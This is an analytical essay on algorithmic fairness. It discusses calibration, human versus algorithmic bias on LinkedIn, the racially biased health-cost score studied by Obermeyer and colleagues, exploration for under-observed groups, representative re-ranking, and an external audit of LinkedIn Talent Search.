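A score can also be accurate about something it shouldn't reward. Suppose members of A and B are equally good contacts, and 60% of viewers connect with members of either group half the time. The other 40% connect with members of A half the time but never with anyone from B. B's overall rate is then 0.3, against 0.5 for A.

If the groups are the same size, a model that ignored group membership would give everyone 0.4, leaving the groups tied. Recalibrating by group would raise A's scores to 0.5 and lower B's to 0.3. B's members would then rank below A's in every list, so some viewers' prejudice would also affect the lists shown to the 60% of viewers who treat both groups alike.

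*Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (Yu and Saint-Jacques, 2022) separates two sources of bias on LinkedIn. Algorithmic bias means that a score underestimates one group relative to another on the outcome it is meant to predict. Human bias means that people treat candidates differently because of their group. For example, when InstaJobs notifies members about vacancies, a recruiter might discriminate against women who apply, or women might not apply for jobs that equally qualified men would.

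Yu and Saint-Jacques argue that scoring errors and human bias need different remedies. Correcting the scores changes who gets a notification but won't make a recruiter fairer. To counter human bias, a platform could tell hesitant members that they rank in the top 10% of applicants, or make experience more prominent than names and photographs. LinkedIn already lets recruiters hide names and photos, according to Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues.

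The distinction helps in choosing a remedy, but it is not clear-cut, because the algorithm learns from what people do. InstaJobs predicted an outcome that depended partly on recruiters' responses, and it under-predicted for men. Yu and Saint-Jacques estimate that correcting the scores would have sent men 17% more notifications and women 22% fewer. If men did better partly because recruiters favoured them, or because qualified women held back, the correction would have penalised women for it. They don't estimate how much of the gap had such causes, and they don't analyse the choice of outcome.

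The correction would have raised the algorithm's own measure of success by less than 1%. With so little to gain, a platform would lose little by examining the outcome before taking away a fifth of women's notifications. It seems easier to justify correcting an older version of People You May Know, LinkedIn's main tool for suggesting contacts. Its scores under-predicted for women, and correcting them would have moved women up by 0.43 places on average. Prejudice against women can't explain why they did better than their scores predicted, although it could mean that even the corrected scores were too low.

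Two changes to the model might limit the damage. The platform could add features that describe the viewer, which would let the model learn which viewers ignore B's members, so that those viewers' behaviour affected mainly their own lists. It could also train the model on a different outcome, such as recruiters' responses when names and photos are hidden.

### A health score calibrated for the wrong outcome

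The clearest measurement of this problem comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which studied the score behind the American health programme mentioned earlier, which gives extra help to patients with complex needs. The study used records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score entered the programme automatically, while doctors considered those above the 55th.

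The algorithm predicted medical costs without using race, and its cost predictions were nearly calibrated. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 the following year and white patients $34,059. Recalibrating by race would have raised Black patients' predicted costs by only about 4%.

But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function. Annual spending on Black patients was $1,801 lower than on white patients with the same number of conditions, probably because they faced barriers to getting care and were treated less well when they got it. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understated their needs.

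Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of the automatically enrolled group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% is an upper estimate because the simulation used illnesses that the hospital recorded in the year the score was supposed to predict.

In a second, more realistic experiment, the researchers trained new models on different outcomes and compared the patients each model placed in the top 3%. Black patients made up 14.1% of this group when the model predicted costs and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The model trained on chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients. Its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model trained on costs. This is a minor drawback, since the programme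 is meant to help sick people.

Human review did little to correct the score. The table compares the patients who actually enrolled, 1.3% of the sample, with groups of the same size that other rules would have selected.

| How patients enter the programme | Black share |
|---|---|
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% |
| Random choice among patients with similar scores | 18.3% |
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% |
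| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% |
| Worst predicted health overall | 29.2% |

Doctors saw information about each patient and could have favoured the sickest, but the result was close to a random choice. People may not correct a mistake in the score even when they have the means, so it may not be enough to reply that a recommender only advises and people make the final decision.

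A new outcome may have its own bias. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have illnesses that nobody has recorded, so a count of diagnoses could still understate need. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* uses the same health data and reports that a method called AEquity could pick the least biased of three outcomes using data from only 1,024 patients. Someone must still think of a better outcome and record it before the method can compare it with the others.

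*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, which otherwise defends accurate scores, calls bias in the recorded outcome perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. If a feature means different things in different groups, engineers can add group membership and let the model learn the difference. They can't correct a biased outcome this way, because the model has no other measure of the outcome to learn from. The paper recommends predicting something that people measure more fairly, such as arrests for violent crime instead of drug offences.

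### Candidates who never appear

Calibration checks use only people whose outcomes the platform has recorded, so they leave out anyone it never shows. Suppose a platform first shows ten members from each of 100 small groups, and the true acceptance rate is 0.4 in every group. By chance, about five groups will produce one acceptance or none. If the model then scores those groups at 0.1 or below, the platform stops showing their members and records no new outcomes that could correct the mistake.

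Groups that were lucky in the trial start with scores that are too high, but they keep being recommended, and the new data soon brings their scores down. Scores that are too low can last indefinitely, and a calibration plot of recent recommendations would not show these errors.

Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues accept this criticism of LinkedIn's approach. They propose keeping the usual ranking in about 95% of sessions. In the other 5%, the system would explore by showing people who might be qualified but about whom it has too little data. These people's responses would go into the training data, and if the people do well, the model would learn to recommend them without further help.

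LinkedIn's figures for the benefits of exploration are hypothetical. In one chart, the split of recommendations between two groups moves from 75% and 25% to 54% and 46%. In another example, a list of 75 men and 25 women grows to 75 men and 40 women. These numbers illustrate the aim of exploration but don't measure how well it works.

The loss in acceptances is easier to estimate. If the people shown in exploratory sessions are half as likely to accept as the usual candidates, using 5% of sessions for exploration loses 2.5% of all acceptances. The time needed to estimate each group's rate depends on how many groups share the exploratory slots. With 10,000 sessions a day and ten slots in each, exploration provides 5,000 slots a day. If 100 groups share them equally, each group gets 100 cases in two days, enough to estimate its rate with a standard error of about 0.05. Collecting 100 cases per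 group would take 200 days with 10,000 groups.

Random exploration can also leave the platform unsure when to stop. If the split between men and women settles at 70 to 30, that may reflect a real difference, or the model may be unable to learn from the new data. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues suggest more targeted methods. A platform could rank candidates by a confidence interval instead of a single estimate. One acceptance in ten showings is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.45, so a system that ranked by the top of the interval would give this group another chance ahead of candidates with a well-established rate of 0.4. The advantage would fade as new data narrowed the interval. Engineers could also raise a group's scores in small steps and check whether its members do better than their old scores predicted.

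The ranking by Rastogi and Joachims has a similar benefit. It requires extra reading, but it shows reviewers more members of the poorly understood group, and the reviewers' decisions then provide data for a better model.

Exploration fills in missing outcomes, but it doesn't remove the effect of viewers' prejudice on those outcomes. If viewers in the exploratory sessions ignore B's members because of their group, the platform will get a precise estimate of a rate that reflects that prejudice.

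### Ranking in proportion to the pool

Some platforms avoid comparing candidates across groups. LinkedIn's engineers reported in 2019 that LinkedIn Talent Search, which recruiters use to find candidates, had adopted representative re-ranking. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. If a group makes up a share p of the candidates who match a search, it should have p·k of the first k places, rounded up or down, for every k. At each position, the system finds the group furthest below its share and adds that group's highest-scoring remaining candidate.

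The system uses scores only to order people within a group. If every woman's score is 0.1 too low, the final list is the same as if the scores were right. Representative re-ranking therefore protects a group from under-prediction without needing outcome data. For the same reason, neither recalibration nor a real difference in prospects between groups affects the list. In the running example, the platform would lose all the gains from recalibration.

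Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues class this method as a measure for equitable outcomes, separate from the equal treatment that LinkedIn requires of its models. That description is fair, because the method guarantees places whether or not the scores are wrong. This is useful when a platform doesn't trust its outcome data. But the method's target is the group's share of the candidates who match the search, so it can't restore people whom an earlier filter removed.

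### The outside audit of Talent Search

Behzad and colleagues tested Talent Search without LinkedIn's help. They used Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version of the recruiting service, to collect rankings of about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches between December 2024 and May 2025. They inferred gender from first names, and a manual check of 5,700 profiles agreed with their labels in 95% of cases. Labels for race were much less reliable, with 72% agreement even when there were only two categories.

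The main analysis covers searches for specific positions, where the researchers could see all or nearly all of the candidates. In almost every search, women made up a smaller share of the first 25 candidates than of the whole list. By about rank 75 to 100, the difference had nearly disappeared.

To compare this with LinkedIn's own results, the researchers used the company's measure, skew:

skew = ln(group's share of the top k / group's share of the pool)

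MinSkew is the skew of the group that fares worst. LinkedIn reported in 2019 that re-ranking had improved the average MinSkew in the top 100 from −0.259 to −0.011, which means the worst-off group went from 77% of its expected share to 99%. In the 12 searches with the most complete data, the audit found values significantly worse than −0.011 at ranks 25, 50, 75 and 100.

This is good evidence that Recruiter Lite did not balance the top ranks as tightly as LinkedIn had described. The test alone doesn't show a disadvantage for women, because a random order would also fail it. With women at 30% of a large pool, a random order would have an average MinSkew of about −0.2 at rank 25. The stronger evidence of a disadvantage is that women were under-represented at the top in search after search.

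Behzad and colleagues also conclude that LinkedIn probably applies some correction, because the gap shrinks further down the list. That inference is weak because the gap would shrink even without a correction. Every group's share must equal its share of the pool by the end of the list, and six of the eight most completely recorded lists had fewer than 200 candidates.

The researchers repeated many searches over five days to see who stayed near the top. Women were about seven percentage points more likely than men to drop out of the first 25 and the first 50 results. Some of the people who dropped out may have found jobs, which the audit could not observe. The searches all came from New York, and Recruiter Lite shows only people within three steps of the user's own network, so the full service might behave differently.

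The audit measured exposure, which doesn't show whether scores are calibrated. A small share of women at the top can result from accurate scores as well as from under-prediction, and re-ranking can produce a proportional list even when the scores are badly wrong. Talent Search's score also combines estimates of whether someone is qualified and whether they will reply, so a difference in willingness to change jobs could affect the ranking.

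LinkedIn had made a promise about representation, and exposure counts are the right evidence for checking it. To test calibration, an auditor would also need to know which candidates recruiters contacted and who replied. The outcome test by Roth and colleagues could then compare neighbouring candidates without using their scores, though prejudiced recruiters would distort its results too. Behzad and colleagues ask LinkedIn to give auditors direct access to search results, test accounts, better demographic data and more documentation, but they don't ask for recruiters' responses.
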